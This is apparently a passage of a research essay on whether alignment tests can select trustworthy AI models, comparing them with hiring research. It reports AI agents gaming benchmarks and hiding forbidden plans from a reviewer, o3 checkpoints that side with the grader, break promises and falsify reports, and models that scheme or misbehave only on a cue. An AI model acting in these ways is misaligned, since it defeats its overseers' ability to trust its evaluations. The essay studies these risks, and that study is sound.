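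But the co-author conceded much of the argument. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until its best testers can no longer make it misbehave, the developer has selected for a model that gets past those testers. The same problem arises with a fixed list, only sooner. The co-author didn't think Anthropic had iterated very hard against the assessment for this release.

The other co-author said the team stopped once it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. The team gave more weight to tests it had not already used heavily. But it did not strictly separate the two groups, and there was no test that it deliberately ignored until the end.

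Both co-authors also said that the assessment wasn't meant to prove the model safe. One of them argued that releasing Claude Opus 4 was justified mainly because it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. That is a reasonable defense of the release, but it doesn't support the hiring argument, which depends on the tests revealing something about a model's dispositions.

### Keeping some tests out of reach

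By April 2026 Anthropic had a more formal arrangement. Its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview compares the way it fixes alignment problems to the usual division of data in machine learning into training, validation and test sets:

- The test set consists of monitoring during training, alignment audits and monitoring of the model in use. Anthropic doesn't train on these or use them to refine a fix.
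- When one of them turns up a problem, Anthropic builds a small fixed test that recreates it. This is the validation set, and staff try different fixes against it.
- The data that actually trains the model comes from a third source, which differs from both.

A fix can pass the small test because it overfits to that test. The audits may still catch this, since nobody has tuned the fix against them.

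For less obvious problems, Anthropic also tries to find the cause before changing anything. Claude had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research because an imbalance between two kinds of safety training data made it refuse prompts written in a certain style. Anthropic corrected the balance without training on any safety research requests, so an improvement on such requests was evidence that the diagnosis was right. Fixing the blackmail problem took several months and training data very unlike the test. Anthropic has deliberately left some other behaviors alone, such as whistleblowing, because it hasn't done the work to understand them.

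When staff tried an early version of Mythos Preview and found problems, Anthropic added training exercises that penalized the bad behavior. It built these exercises without checking them against any of its tests.

This is a much better procedure than adjusting a model until it passes the audit. The audits still affect training, as Anthropic acknowledges, because they determine which problems staff try to fix. This influence is slow and indirect, but it can build up if successive models go through the same kind of audit. The audits also protect against a fix that works only on the validation questions, but not necessarily against a fault that neither the questions nor the audits can detect.

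The separation has failed at least once. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the code that assigned rewards access to the model's chain of thought. The error affected some office tasks, some science and engineering problems, and tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A reward that depends on the reasoning could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which would weaken every later test that relies on reading it. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without showing it. Some of the fine-tuning data had also passed through filters with access to earlier models' reasoning.

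Anthropic judged overall that there was a low risk that Mythos Preview had overfitted to its alignment tests. An outsider can't check this, since it depends on what staff did with the results of hundreds of small experiments. Employers don't have this problem with a reference from an applicant's previous job, because they had no part in producing it.

### Automated researchers and the tests they climb

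AI agents can now do the adjusting much faster than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, released in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to fix ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests), and tried again. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

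This case falls between rejecting a model that fails and training it to pass. The agents never saw the test questions, and no weight update used a test score. But they knew which benchmarks they had to improve on, and they could see how well every earlier method had done.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score each method closed. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. More importantly, the top method for every fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never been told about. The researchers then used this hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods for further tests. That made it a validation set, so they kept a separate audit for the end, in which another AI invents new situations and holds longer conversations with the model. The chosen methods also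 beat the untrained model in this audit on almost every fault.

Many rounds of adjustment can therefore produce real improvements, but the variety of the tests seems to matter a great deal. In another experiment, the agents worked on prompt injection, a fault in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, and had only one benchmark to improve on. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on one of the benchmarks the agents hadn't used and −11.9% on the other, meaning that the model got worse. Three teams working on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training, got similar results. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but on average the winners did almost no better than the untrained model on the others.

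For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues also ran the audit on methods from different parts of the ranking. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods with middling scores were much safer than those with poor scores, but the top-scoring method was hardly any safer than a middling one. The benchmarks seem to have identified bad methods well but been little use for ranking good ones. Chen and colleagues caution that eight methods are too few to establish this. If the pattern holds more widely, a developer could use its tests to reject the worse half of its candidates, but would gain little by insisting on the top scorer.

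The agents also found an easy way to look safe, by refusing more requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this. In a week-long run on a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, they scored each version on ten kinds of bad behavior at once and rejected any that refused clearly more harmless requests than the untrained model did. The version with the highest score, 48.0, would have won without this check, but it failed. The best version that passed scored 21.6.

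The winning version only just passed. Its measured rate of over-refusal was slightly worse than the limit, but the measurement was too uncertain to count as a failure. This is likely to happen when a developer picks the highest-scoring candidate among those that pass some other test, if scores rise as candidates get closer to that test's limit. The winner will then tend to be close to the limit, or slightly over it and passed by chance.

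Chen and colleagues searched the records for cheating by the agents and found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping that random variation would produce a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts the agents made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only the resubmissions worked, and one of them reached the top three methods for its fault, though none became the method that the researchers reported.

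A human developer could do the same thing without meaning to cheat, by rerunning a test after a disappointing result and keeping the better score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even the ordinary winners in the study are subject to the winner's curse, since each had the best of roughly 150 scores.

The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers who contributed ideas to the study, so a developer can afford far more attempts against the same tests than when people did the work. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But in this trial the agent was optimizing its score on the audit itself, which the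 main study had kept until last, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the audit results for the small models.

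## What employers know about applicants who perform for the test

Job applicants know when they are taking a test, and many prepare for it. But employers can hire people, watch them work for a year, and then check whether the test predicted how well they did. Psychologists have collected such results for decades, so there is much better data on choosing people than on choosing AI models.

### How well hiring methods predict performance

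For many years, the standard figures for how well hiring methods predict job performance came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that these methods are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than researchers had thought.

The error was in a statistical adjustment. Suppose a company compares its current staff's test scores with their performance. If it hired only high scorers, the staff will have similar scores, and the correlation will be lower than among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upward. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that researchers generally took the size of the adjustment from studies that had tested applicants before hiring, where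 the effect can be large. They also applied it to studies of current staff, which make up about 80% of the total. Those staff had usually been hired by some other method, so their scores on the test being studied were hardly more alike than the applicants' would have been.

| Method | 1998 estimate of validity | 2022 estimate | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
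| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The last column is included because validity varies a lot across settings. In about one setting in ten, a structured interview would have a validity below 0.18.

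The figure for cognitive tests has since fallen again, to 0.23. The new figure is based on 113 studies from this century, while the older one relied on studies at least 50 years old, many of which covered manufacturing jobs. One likely reason for the drop is that employers now count teamwork as part of performance.

Taylor and Russell's 1939 range for hiring tests, 0.20 to 0.50, still covers almost every method in the table. An employer can do better by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues estimate that six common ones together reach 0.61, compared with 0.66 on the older figures.

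Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that the new ranking compares adjusted figures with unadjusted ones, so some of the differences between methods may not be real. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, defend their approach, replying that most of the criticisms have nothing to do with the principle of conservative estimation. The dispute matters to an employer choosing between an interview and an ability test, but it matters less here because even the 1998 figures go no higher than 0.54.

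Integrity tests are the closest human equivalent to a test for alignment, since they are meant to identify people who will steal, cheat or skip work. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) pooled 104 studies and found a validity of only 0.15 for job performance. Studies by the tests' own publishers averaged 0.27, and those by other researchers averaged 0.12.

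The tests seemed to predict misconduct better, with a correlation of 0.32, but this depended heavily on how researchers measured misconduct. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when the figures came from company records and 0.11 when other people reported it. Someone who admits to bad behavior on a test will probably admit to it on a survey too, so the 0.42 may partly reflect candor. But company records miss whatever nobody caught, which would make a good test look worse than it is. An employer can't learn from either figure how well the test detects careful thieves.

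### What people can do and what they will do

Nearly everyone checks the mirrors during a driving test. The examiner learns that the driver knows how to check them, which is useful, but not whether the driver will still do it next year.

Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, trace the distinction between maximum and typical performance to the psychologist Lee Cronbach. Tests of maximum performance measure how well people do when they try their hardest. Tests of typical performance measure "not what the person can do but what he does".

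In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the idea to work itself. People show their maximum performance when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and are evaluated briefly enough to stay focused. They show their typical performance when they aren't thinking about evaluation, nobody has told them to make a special effort, and the record covers a long period. Most real situations fall somewhere between these two sets of conditions.

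The researchers measured how many items each supermarket cashier processed per minute in four separate weeks, and compared this with a test of maximum speed lasting only minutes. The weekly figures correlated at 0.80 with one another, and the four weeks together had a reliability of 0.95, so ordinary speed was stable and the researchers could measure it almost without error. Across later research on many kinds of work, typical and maximum performance correlate at only about 0.42. If cashiers are like other workers, a cashier's speed in one ordinary week predicts their speed in the next much better than a speed test does.

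The usual explanation is that almost everyone tries hard under observation, so the remaining differences in performance mostly reflect ability. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this with 138 people who looked up product prices on two retailers' websites for an hour and a half. Another eight people gave up because the task was so dull. During the part of the session held under maximum-performance conditions, people tried harder. Their performance was then less closely related to their effort and more closely related to their knowledge and skill.

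Klehe and Latham found a similar pattern among 167 business students, whose classmates rated their teamwork. One set of ratings covered ordinary work during the term, and the other covered a five-day period of maximum performance. Measures of ability predicted both sets of ratings, but measures of motivation predicted only the ratings of ordinary work.

An observed test may still reveal something about how people behave when nobody is watching. In an earlier study, Klehe and Latham found that two kinds of structured interview predicted typical teamwork better than maximum teamwork. One kind asked applicants what they had done in past situations, and the other asked what they would do in future ones. The applicants knew they were being interviewed, but asking about choices instead of skills still seems to have brought out something about their everyday behavior.

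An employer may also decide that it doesn't need to test typical performance. Sackett has suggested that a company with good training and leadership might select for maximum performance and rely on its management to get people to work close to that level.

### How much applicants inflate their scores

Tests of typical behavior often have to rely on people's descriptions of themselves, and applicants can usually guess the best answer. For example, an applicant can tell that an employer would want them to agree with "I don't like to waste time." When researchers tell people to fake their answers, personality scores rise by nearly half a standard deviation on average.

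*The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions* (Rosse, Stecher and colleagues, 1998) examined whether real applicants do this. The researchers gave a personality test to 197 people applying to a property management firm at a Colorado ski resort, mostly for seasonal jobs such as housekeeper and front desk clerk. They gave the same test to 73 current employees, who knew that management wouldn't see their answers. The test included questions from a scale designed to detect deliberate faking.

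Applicants scored 1.09 standard deviations higher than employees on the faking scale. They also described themselves more favorably on almost every trait, by 0.65 standard deviations on average and 0.54 for conscientiousness. The exception was excitement seeking, which few people would emphasize to an employer. The firm had hired similar people from the same area for years, so the applicants probably weren't that much more conscientious than the employees.

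The ranking changed because some applicants inflated their scores far more than others. About 13% scored at least three standard deviations above the employees' average on the faking scale, which Rosse and colleagues counted as extreme. They ranked the 162 applicants with complete data by conscientiousness and worked out how many extreme scorers the firm would have hired using that ranking alone.

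| Share of applicants hired | Number hired | Extreme scorers on the faking scale | Their share of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 162 | 21 | 13% |
| 50% | 81 | 19 | 23% |
| 20% | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| 10% | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| 5% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The 88% is only seven people out of eight. Some of the extreme scorers may also have been unusually well-behaved people who answered truthfully, since the faking scale correlated with some of the desirable traits even among employees, who had little reason to fake. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss, and we should expect it whenever some candidates can raise their scores and others can't or don't. In the earlier calculation, for example, the schemers scored half a standard deviation higher than other models.

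Subtracting the faking score from the conscientiousness score reduced the number of extreme scorers in the top eight from seven to four, but in the top sixteen only from nine to eight. In research that compared people's answers with and without a reason to distort them, common correction methods didn't accurately identify who had distorted their answers. However, many of the people who had still didn't score high enough to reach the top, which is somewhat reassuring.

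Replacing the questionnaire with an interview doesn't solve the problem either. Interviewers can barely detect faking, according to the research that Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) review.

### Whether faking makes the test worse

Many psychologists have nevertheless concluded that faking does little harm. Barrick and Mount (1996), in *Effects of impression management and self-deception on the predictive validity of personality constructs*, found that people do distort their answers. But when they and several other teams corrected for the distortion, personality scores didn't predict performance significantly better. A meta-analysis, which pools many studies, found that the tendency to give socially desirable answers had almost no correlation with job performance (0.01) or misconduct (−0.03).

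Faking might be a useful skill. A hotel clerk who can guess what an employer wants to hear may also be good at guessing what guests want to hear. Buehl and colleagues note that some models predict faking will make selection worse, while others predict it can improve validity in certain cases. Rosse and colleagues say it depends on the job, and that an auditor who prefers the welcome answer to the correct one could be a serious problem.

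They also argue that a correlation is the wrong measure because it summarizes the whole range of applicants, while an employer hires only from the top, where the fakers are concentrated. As a made-up example, suppose 10% of applicants fake, faking adds one standard deviation to their scores, and the test has a validity of 0.30 among fakers and among honest applicants. If fakers are as good at the job as everyone else, the validity for the whole group falls only to 0.29. A researcher would almost certainly miss that drop, but fakers would make up a third of the top-scoring 10%.

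If fakers are half a standard deviation worse at the job than honest applicants, the overall validity drops to 0.24. This table gives performance in standard deviations from the average honest applicant.

| Share hired | Fakers among those hired | Average performance of those hired | Average performance of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 33% | 0.32 | −0.09 |
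| 1% | 56% | 0.44 | −0.05 |

As the employer becomes choosier, both the share of fakers among its hires and the hires' average performance rise. Both sides of the debate can therefore be right, since the test is worth using even though more than half of the top 1% cheated on it. The fakers in the top 10% have an average performance of −0.17, slightly worse than that of the applicants the employer rejected, but the honest applicants hired with them more than offset this.

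This depends on the fakers being only somewhat worse. If they were two standard deviations worse, the top 1% would average −0.41 and the rejected applicants −0.20, so the employer would do better to hire from the people it turned down. Rosse and colleagues didn't measure anyone's job performance, so we can't tell from their results which case applied to the ski resort.

*Exploring the Impact of Faking on Multi-Stage Selection Systems* (Komar, Brown and Robie, 2008) describes a simulation in which combining a conscientiousness test with other measures didn't remove the harm that faking did to performance. Another test helps most if the people who faked the first one can't fake it too.

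### References and probation

Employers can use references and probation to find out how an applicant typically performs. A former manager has seen plenty of the applicant's everyday work, but may not be frank about someone the company is glad to lose.

Probation lets the employer observe a new employee directly. It lasts much longer than an interview, so the employee has to keep up any pretense for weeks or months. But the employee knows that the employer is still deciding, so the employer sees a mixture of typical and maximum performance.

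Economists argue for probation because it sorts people. The employer can dismiss those who do badly, and people who expect to fail may not apply. Another possibility is that probation only makes everyone behave well until it ends.

Whether probation deters people who would work hard only until it ends depends partly on how much they dislike the work. Suppose, using invented figures, that a worker would give up $1,000 a month to be allowed to do very little. Three months of real work is then as bad for this person as losing $3,000. If a secure job afterward is worth $20,000 more to them than their next best option, it makes sense to work hard for three months and then stop. Probation would have to last more than 20 months to deter them. Stopping is much riskier if the employer can still dismiss people easily after probation.

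Attendance and output records can help show whether probation sorts people or only restrains them. People who pass should carry on much as before if it sorts them, but should start to miss more days or do less work soon after it ends if it only restrains them. A decline doesn't prove that they were pretending, because Klehe and Anderson mention that newcomers often have a "honeymoon" and may lose motivation once they discover the job's disadvantages. A sudden change in the week that probation ends would be better evidence of pretense than a gradual one.

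A longer probation works best against laziness, because a lazy person finds each extra month of hard work unpleasant. It does much less against an embezzler, who may not mind doing honest work for a year while waiting for access to the accounts.

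## Models that behave well because they are observed

A schemer could pass a developer's tests much as an embezzler passes probation, by behaving well while observed. In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation for a single test, every misaligned model had the same chance of passing. If some of them pass on purpose, more testing can make the released model less trustworthy.

### A pool with three kinds of candidate

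Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidates. Of these, 100 are aligned and pass any given test 90% of the time, since even a well-meaning model makes mistakes. Another 850 are openly misaligned, which means that they behave in tests as they would anywhere else, and they pass 5% of the time. The remaining 50 are schemers and always pass. The tests are independent, and the developer discards any model that fails one. (All of these numbers are invented.)

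| Tests passed | Aligned | Openly misaligned | Schemers | Aligned share | Schemer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 850 | 50 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 90 | 43 | 50 | 49% | 27% |
| 2 | 81 | 2 | 50 | 61% | 38% |
| 5 | 59 | 0 | 50 | 54% | 46% |
| 10 | 35 | 0 | 50 | 41% | 59% |
| 20 | 12 | 0 | 50 | 20% | 80% |

The first test removes 95% of the openly misaligned models and only 10% of the aligned ones, so the chance that a surviving model is misaligned falls from 90% to 51%. A second test lowers it to 39%. After that, almost no openly misaligned models are left, and each further test removes 10% of the remaining aligned models and none of the schemers.

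So selection removes 850 of the 900 models with bad dispositions in this case. It also raises the share of schemers in the pool from one in 20 to more than half. Whether the developer is better off after ten tests than after none depends on how much worse a schemer is than an openly misaligned model. An openly misaligned model would probably show its faults soon after release, and the developer could withdraw it.

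Part of the damage comes from requiring a perfect record, which rejects aligned models that fail even one test. If the developer accepted any model that passed at least seven of the ten tests, it would keep almost all the aligned models and still remove nearly all the openly misaligned ones. Of the models it accepted, 66% would be aligned. No minimum score can raise that share much, because the pool started with two aligned models for every schemer.

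The schemers also make the developer's training methods look better than they are. About one candidate in 12 passes all ten tests, but without the schemers it would be one in 27.

### How common and how skilled the schemers are

The result depends heavily on the share of schemers in the pool. If it were 1% instead of 5%, 78% of the models that passed all ten tests would be aligned. That figure would rise to 97% if the share were 0.1%, and fall to 15% if it were 20%. The developer can't easily infer this share from test results, because aligned models and schemers both tend to pass. A large pool would give some evidence, since the number of models still passing would stop falling once only schemers were left. But a few extremely reliable aligned models would produce the same pattern.

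The schemers' skill matters just as much. This table goes back to a pool with 5% schemers and lets them slip up sometimes.

| How often schemers pass a test | Aligned share after one test | Aligned share after ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49% | 41% |
| 95% | 50% | 54% |
| 90% | 51% | 67% |
| 80% | 52% | 87% |
| 50% | 57% | 99.9% |

In this example, aligned models pass each test 90% of the time. A long series of tests favors schemers if they pass more often than that and weeds them out if they pass less often. A schemer that slips up one time in five will rarely pass ten tests in a row, although a single test would barely distinguish it from one that never slips up. This assumes that its slips are independent, but a schemer that has learned to recognize one of the developer's tests may recognize all of them.

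A developer should therefore also avoid tests that honest models often fail. If aligned models passed 99% of the time and schemers always passed, ten tests would leave a pool that was 64% aligned instead of 41%.

### Why different motives can earn the same reward

These calculations assume that some models are schemers. In December 2025 the researcher Alex Mallen described the behavioral selection model, a way to think about how schemers might arise. It mostly restates older arguments in terms of one principle, that training strengthens whatever inside a model leads to rewarded behavior.

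Training strengthens what Mallen calls cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that influence what it does. A motivation is a pattern that favors actions the model expects to lead to a particular result. Even wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one would count.

Suppose a model is trained to write code, and its reward combines the number of test cases its code passes with a score from another model. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself and does whatever seems likely to earn it. A schemer wants something it can get only after release, such as a world full of paperclips, but it also tries to earn the reward so that it keeps its influence until then. A model with a patchwork of narrower habits, such as pleasing the scoring model in one setting and passing test cases in another, could earn just as much. Developers can't tell these motives apart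 by reward alone, because they all produce the same behavior during training.

A model with the motive the developer wanted may earn less reward. If a test case is wrong, a model that cares about correct code will fail it, while a model that cares about passing will write code to match the mistake.

The motive a model ends up with therefore depends partly on which motives are easiest to produce through training. Mallen lists considerations that point in different directions. Almost any of a great many possible long-term goals would make a model scheme, whereas there is roughly one way to follow instructions. But a schemer has to reason from a distant goal to the task in front of it, which is slower than acting on a simple habit. Pretraining also strongly influences the outcome. Current models often finish training without ever trying some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, so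 Mallen doesn't expect that the most rewarded motive will automatically be the one a model ends up with.

The model becomes more relevant to hiring once the developer starts testing. Suppose the developer makes a believable offer of high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even though the developer will then reject it or try to train the tendency away. A schemer declines so that it will be released. In another invented example, 100 candidates include 50 aligned models, 30 reward-seekers and 20 schemers. If the offer exposes 24 of the reward-seekers and the developer rejects them, the aligned share of the remaining candidates rises from 50% to 66%, and the schemers' share rises from 20% to 26%. The developer should use this test, but it raises the odds of getting a schemer as well as the odds of getting an aligned model.

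Mallen thinks schemers are notably less likely than reward-seekers to fail such inspections, though they could still fail if they misread their situation or if the developer could see enough of their internal workings. Mallen also acknowledges that the approach may be too simple. A model punished early in training for crude cheating might never try a subtle form that would have worked, and the order of events in training would then matter more than which motive fits the reward best.

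Reward is only one of the things a model might pursue in order to be selected. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses its title as the name for models with any such aim, and says it is far from certain that they will arise. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that they are more likely than classic schemers and easier to defend against. Two copies of a reward-seeker generally have no shared goal, because each cares only about the reward for its own current actions, and many fitness-seekers would take little to satisfy. If this is right, the misaligned models that survive a developer's tests may be less dangerous than the calculation with schemers suggests, at least until they are far more capable than people.

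### Checkpoints that side with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about reward-seeking in checkpoints of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The paper counts a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work. A reward-seeker and an aligned model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers had to change what the model believed about the grader.

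Stating a new belief about the grader's preferences in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and news articles, that present the grader's preferences as fact.

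In a typical experiment, one copy of the model learned from documents that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then writes more list comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to put the two parties in conflict because, in early trials without an opposing party, models generalized the described preference to everyone else.

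To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model had learned to please, except that the model trained to please the user leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks.

They then tested four checkpoints from one o3 run that trained for capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the models' preference for the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

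The most striking result concerns honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Model believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

This is close to the worst case for a developer choosing between checkpoints. If the test made it obvious that honesty counted, the late checkpoint would look better because it would break its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24%. But the same checkpoint breaks its promise 87% of the time when it believes the opposite. A second test, which puts the model under pressure to falsify reports to regulators, produced a similar pattern. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by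 Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*) write in a shorter account of the work that a good score then no longer separates aligned models from models that will behave badly in new situations.

OpenAI did not release these versions, and safety training might have changed the result. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of invented documents, so the documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, but that doesn't explain the difference between the two columns.

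Training a model to cheat seems to encourage the same tendency. Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack. For list comprehensions, the gap between the two copies, which measures how far a model sides with the grader, was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the reward hacker. Similar training raised the gap less in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

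*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the o3 finding by applying the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was a one-person project done during a course, but it is a reason not to assume that every run produces reward-seekers. It also suggests that candidates can differ in this disposition, which is mildly good news for a developer with several recipes.

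### How training spreads traits that nobody rewarded

Why would a trait like this become more common when the developer never meant to reward it? Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that training follows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

T is the average level of some trait in the model's responses, and s is how strongly a particular response shows it. ω is the factor by which a training step changes the probability of that response, so ω = 1.1 means the response became 10% more likely. The first term on the right is the covariance of ω and s. It is positive when the responses that become more likely also tend to show more of the trait. The second term accounts for any change in how strongly the same response shows the trait. For a trait visible in the text, such as flattery, that term is zero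 because the update doesn't change how flattering a given response is.

Suppose 20% of a model's responses are flattering, and a training step makes each of those 10% more likely and all the others 2.5% less likely. The covariance is 0.02, so the share of flattering responses rises from 20% to 22%. This can happen even if the reward is for something else, such as correct answers, as long as flattering responses earn more of it. Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads this way a hitchhiker.

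The researchers tested the equation on a small Qwen model that was learning to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, and the suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The model earned a reward only for correct answers. The researchers measured how far a wrong suggestion pulled the model's answers, and the equation closely matched how this pull changed over 100 updates.

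The equation also describes selection among finished models. In the pool of 1,000, a schemer is certain to pass the first test, while the average candidate has an 18% chance. A schemer's ω is therefore about 5.5, and multiplying the schemers' initial 5% share by ω gives their 27% share after the test. Here the second term is zero for every trait, hidden or visible, because rejecting some models leaves the others unchanged.

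Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (first author Teun van der Weij, 2026) tries to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training will favor strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* proposes the same thing based on a simplified mathematical model. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at first, enough variety in the training tasks can make it dominant, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, unlike a trick that works in only one. This is a problem for developers, who have good reasons to train on varied tasks.

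### Misbehavior that depends on a cue

A model can also pass its tests and misbehave later without seeking reward or having any plan. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) went back to the models that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Other researchers had proposed ways to prevent this, such as mixing the bad data with a larger amount of harmless data, or training on harmless data afterwards. These remedies appeared to work on the usual test, eight open-ended questions such as how to make a quick buck. Dubiński and colleagues then asked the same questions with some added detail that resembled the bad training data.

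In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Every recipe for a fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the others were normal. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. But when the question about being bored on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

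The table gives the results for this and some of the other training mixtures.

| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Answer in the form of Python code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Answer in the form of Python code | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
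| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | Answer in the form of Python code | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Preparing materials for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Training on harmless conversations afterwards removed most of the problem, even with the cue. Mixing harmless data in with the insecure code was much less effective. GPT-4o passed the ordinary test even when 90% of its training data was insecure code, but a quarter of its answers were misaligned when the cue was present.

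These models had learned to behave badly in one kind of context, which the ordinary test didn't include, and there is no sign that they were hiding anything. But a developer who doesn't know the cue can't tell them from schemers, because both pass every time. Suppose 85 of the 850 openly misaligned models in the earlier pool misbehaved only in response to some cue that none of the ten tests contained. Then 21% of the survivors would be aligned, instead of 41%.

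A model like this is easier to catch than a schemer because it doesn't try to work out what the developer is looking for. The developer can also search the training data for likely cues, whereas an employer has no comparable record of an applicant's childhood. But a real training set is enormous, and the cue can be quite remote from the harm. For example, a model trained on poisonous fish recipes also misbehaved when asked about making money in the maritime industry.

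Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behavior, so that the model is less likely to adopt it as part of its general character. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that leads GPT-4.1 to identify as Adolf Hitler when a question has a particular format. They trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds, and excluded one from later comparisons because the remedy failed in it. In the usual test, four models never claimed to be Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without the instruction. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%.

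A loosely related instruction, to be funny when roleplaying, had very different effects on models trained with different seeds. Some still never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. In the refusal experiments by Chang and colleagues, post-training siblings had been almost interchangeable. Here the choice between siblings would matter, but they looked much the same on the ordinary test, so a developer would see the difference only if it thought to try that instruction.

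Inoculation prompting worked better when a model trained on responses it had written itself, as in reinforcement learning. In a test with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original training instruction 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Training on its own responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not a Qwen model.

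### Models that recognize a test

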